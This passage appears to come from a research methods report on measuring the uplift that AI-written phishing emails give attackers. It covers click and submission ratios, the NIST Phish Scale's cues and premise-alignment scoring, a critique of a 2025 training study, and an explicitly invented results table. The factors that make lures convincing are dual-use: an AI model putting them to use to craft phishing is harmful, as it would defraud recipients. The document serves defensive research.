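Researchers who can record only clicks can still report how uplift would change with *q*₁/*q*₀, where *q*₁ is the share of clicks on AI-written messages that end in a gain for the attacker and *q*₀ is the same share for human-written messages. Uplift is the click ratio multiplied by *q*₁/*q*₀. The table shows the uplift for two click ratios from the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, with *q*₁/*q*₀ ranging from 0.5 to 2.

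| *q*₁/*q*₀ | Personalised AI against generic emails | Personalised AI against personalised human emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) | 0.22 (0.15–0.31) |
| 0.75 | 1.4 (0.9–1.9) | 0.32 (0.23–0.47) |
| 1 | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) | 0.43 (0.30–0.62) |
| 1.5 | 2.7 (1.8–3.8) | 0.65 (0.45–0.93) |
| 2 | 3.6 (2.4–5.0) | 0.86 (0.60–1.24) |

The human author's lead over AI is more robust than AI's lead over generic emails, which disappears within the range. The human author's lead disappears only if a click on an AI-written email is at least 2.3 times as likely to end in a gain as a click on the human author's email.

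Researchers should choose the range before they see the click rates, so that they cannot pick one that protects their conclusion. There is little evidence to guide the choice beyond the comparison of GPT-4 with a communications professional, where the ratios for data entries per click were 0.7 to 1.1. A range of 0.5 to 2 allows for larger differences. Unlike a confidence interval, the range does not indicate how likely any value is.

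### Estimating the later step in a second sample

Another option is to measure clicks in the large study and submissions in a smaller group of people who have agreed to take part in research. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of clickers in that group who submit the form after an AI-written and a human-written lure, then:

estimated uplift in submissions = (*p*₁ / *p*₀ in the main study) × (*s*₁ / *s*₀ in the consenting sample)

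A difference in how often volunteers and employees submit does not bias this estimate, provided that the ratio *s*₁/*s*₀ is the same in both groups and both receive the same kinds of lure. The ratios would differ if, for example, volunteers examined every landing page so carefully that a convincing email did not make them more likely to submit, while busy employees were less careful after an email about their own work.

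*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* found that its security warning had a weaker effect when people received the phishing email in their real inboxes than when they played a role in a survey, so volunteers in a study may not respond like employees at work. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the click ratio in the two samples. If AI doubles clicks among employees but not among volunteers, the volunteers' submissions are probably a poor guide too.

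The second sample also adds uncertainty. Suppose the main study finds a click ratio of 1.8, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.5. In the consenting sample, 100 people click in each arm, and 40 submit the form after an AI-written email and 50 after a human-written one. The estimated uplift in submissions is 1.8 × 40/50, or about 1.4, with an interval of about 0.9 to 2.3. That interval includes 1, so the combined estimate doesn't show an advantage for AI, although the clicks alone did. The consenting sample may also need to be large, because at a click rate of 10% it takes 1,000 people to get 100 clickers.

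If the organisation allows a form for only some of its employees, choosing them at random is better than recruiting volunteers, because their submission rates then apply to everyone else in the study, apart from sampling error.

### Rating how hard a lure is to detect

Two studies can find different uplift only because one used easier lures. The NIST Phish Scale is an attempt to measure how hard a lure is to detect, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to combine its two ratings.

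Raters first count cues, which are features that might reveal the email as phishing or persuade someone to click. The guide lists 23 types, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, threats and limited-time offers. They count every instance separately, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical errors make five cues.

The other rating, premise alignment, measures how well the story fits the recipients' work. Raters give an even score from 0 to 8 to each of five elements:

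1. The email imitates a workplace process.
2. It is relevant to the recipients' jobs.
3. It fits current events inside or outside the organisation.
4. It makes people worry about what will happen if they do not click.
5. Training or warnings have covered this kind of email.

The total is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

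| Number of cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Steves and colleagues developed the scale with seven exercises at NIST. The three emails they rated very difficult had click rates of 21% to 49%, and the other four had rates of 9% to 12%. They used the same click rates to decide how many cues counted as few, some or many, so the match between ratings and click rates is not an independent test of the scale.

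### The scale in a 2025 training study

Rozema and Davis tried the scale on a much larger group, 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned 6,023 of them to video lectures with a quiz and 6,026 to the same lectures plus interactive exercises, while 462 had no training until after the study. Each employee later received one of 19 simulated phishing emails. Two members of the firm's security staff rated each email independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

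Employees clicked on 7.0% of emails rated easy, 8.7% of those rated medium and 15.0% of those rated hard. Rozema and Davis call this the first large-scale validation of the difficulty scale. Difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, but most people do not click on any given email, so even a useful rating will explain little of the variation between individuals.

More seriously, the published ratings do not follow NIST's table. The paper's appendix gives scores for 18 of the emails. Three of these have 14 cues and medium alignment, but the one with a spreadsheet attached is labelled easy, while the one with a Word document and the one about a shared recording are labelled hard. By NIST's rules, none of the seven "hard" emails is very difficult, and two are in the least difficult category. Two of the eight "easy" emails are very difficult. The labels did predict clicks,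 perhaps because the security staff had good judgement, but this is weak evidence for the scale.

The study's main finding was that training made no significant difference to the click rate, which was 10.5% with training and 9.8% without. But the control group was so small that this difference has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Training could have reduced clicks by a fifth without the study detecting it, and adding more trained employees would hardly have helped. An AI phishing study that sends thousands of automated emails but only a hundred written by hand has the same weakness.

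### Does the scale make AI and human lures comparable?

The scale can describe the emails in each arm, but adjusting the comparison for it may remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Suppose that AI-assisted and unassisted authors each write 30 lures. Very difficult lures get submissions from 4% of recipients and the rest from 2%, whoever wrote them. If 25 of the AI-assisted lures and 10 of the unassisted ones are very difficult, the average submission rates are 3.7% and 2.7%, an uplift of about 1.4. Comparing only lures with the same rating would give an uplift of 1, because it leaves out the effect of AI assistance on how many lures are very difficult.

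The scale's cue count is also a problem. Posing as a colleague and imitating a business process both add to the count, which makes an email look easier to detect, although these tactics may be what makes a personalised email convincing. The alignment score should offset some of this, but it describes how well one email suits a group. When every recipient gets a different email, raters have to score each email for one person, and almost all of the emails may have strong alignment.

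Rozema and Davis themselves question whether the scale will remain useful for AI-written phishing, which may lack the errors the scale is meant to detect. They suggest measuring difficulty by how often a lure succeeds in a large, randomly chosen control group. Researchers could build on this by sending the same human-written email to a random group in every study. If that email got submissions from 1% of people at one organisation and 4% at another, readers would know before comparing the AI results that the populations or their defences differed.

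Ratings are still worth publishing if the raters don't know who wrote each email and finish before the emails are sent. They can show, for example, that writers who used AI chose more relevant stories and made fewer mistakes.

### A model results table

The table below shows an invented study with 2,400 people in each arm, and all its percentages use that base. The researchers removed automated clicks. AI increases clicks by 80% but submissions by only 50%, and it reduces reports by about a fifth. To calculate submissions before the first report, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 recipients from the logs. The last row assumes that a submission in the AI arm is between 0.75 and 1.33 times as likely to lead to compromise as one in the other arm.

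| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 2,328 (97.0%) | 2,352 (98.0%) | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | +1.0 points |
| Recorded as opened | 960 (40.0%) | 1,080 (45.0%) | 1.13 (1.05–1.20) | +5.0 points |
| Clicked | 120 (5.0%) | 216 (9.0%) | 1.80 (1.45–2.23) | +4.0 points |
| **Submitted the form (main outcome)** | 48 (2.0%) | 72 (3.0%) | 1.50 (1.05–2.15) | +1.0 points |
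| **Reported (second main outcome)** | 216 (9.0%) | 168 (7.0%) | 0.78 (0.64–0.94) | −2.0 points |
| Reported without clicking | 204 (8.5%) | 156 (6.5%) | 0.76 (0.63–0.93) | −2.0 points |
| Submissions before the first report, per 50 recipients | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.9 | +0.20 |
| Author's time per email | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 0.14 | −6 minutes |
| Account compromised | Not measured | Not measured | 1.1 to 2.0 under the stated assumption | Unknown |
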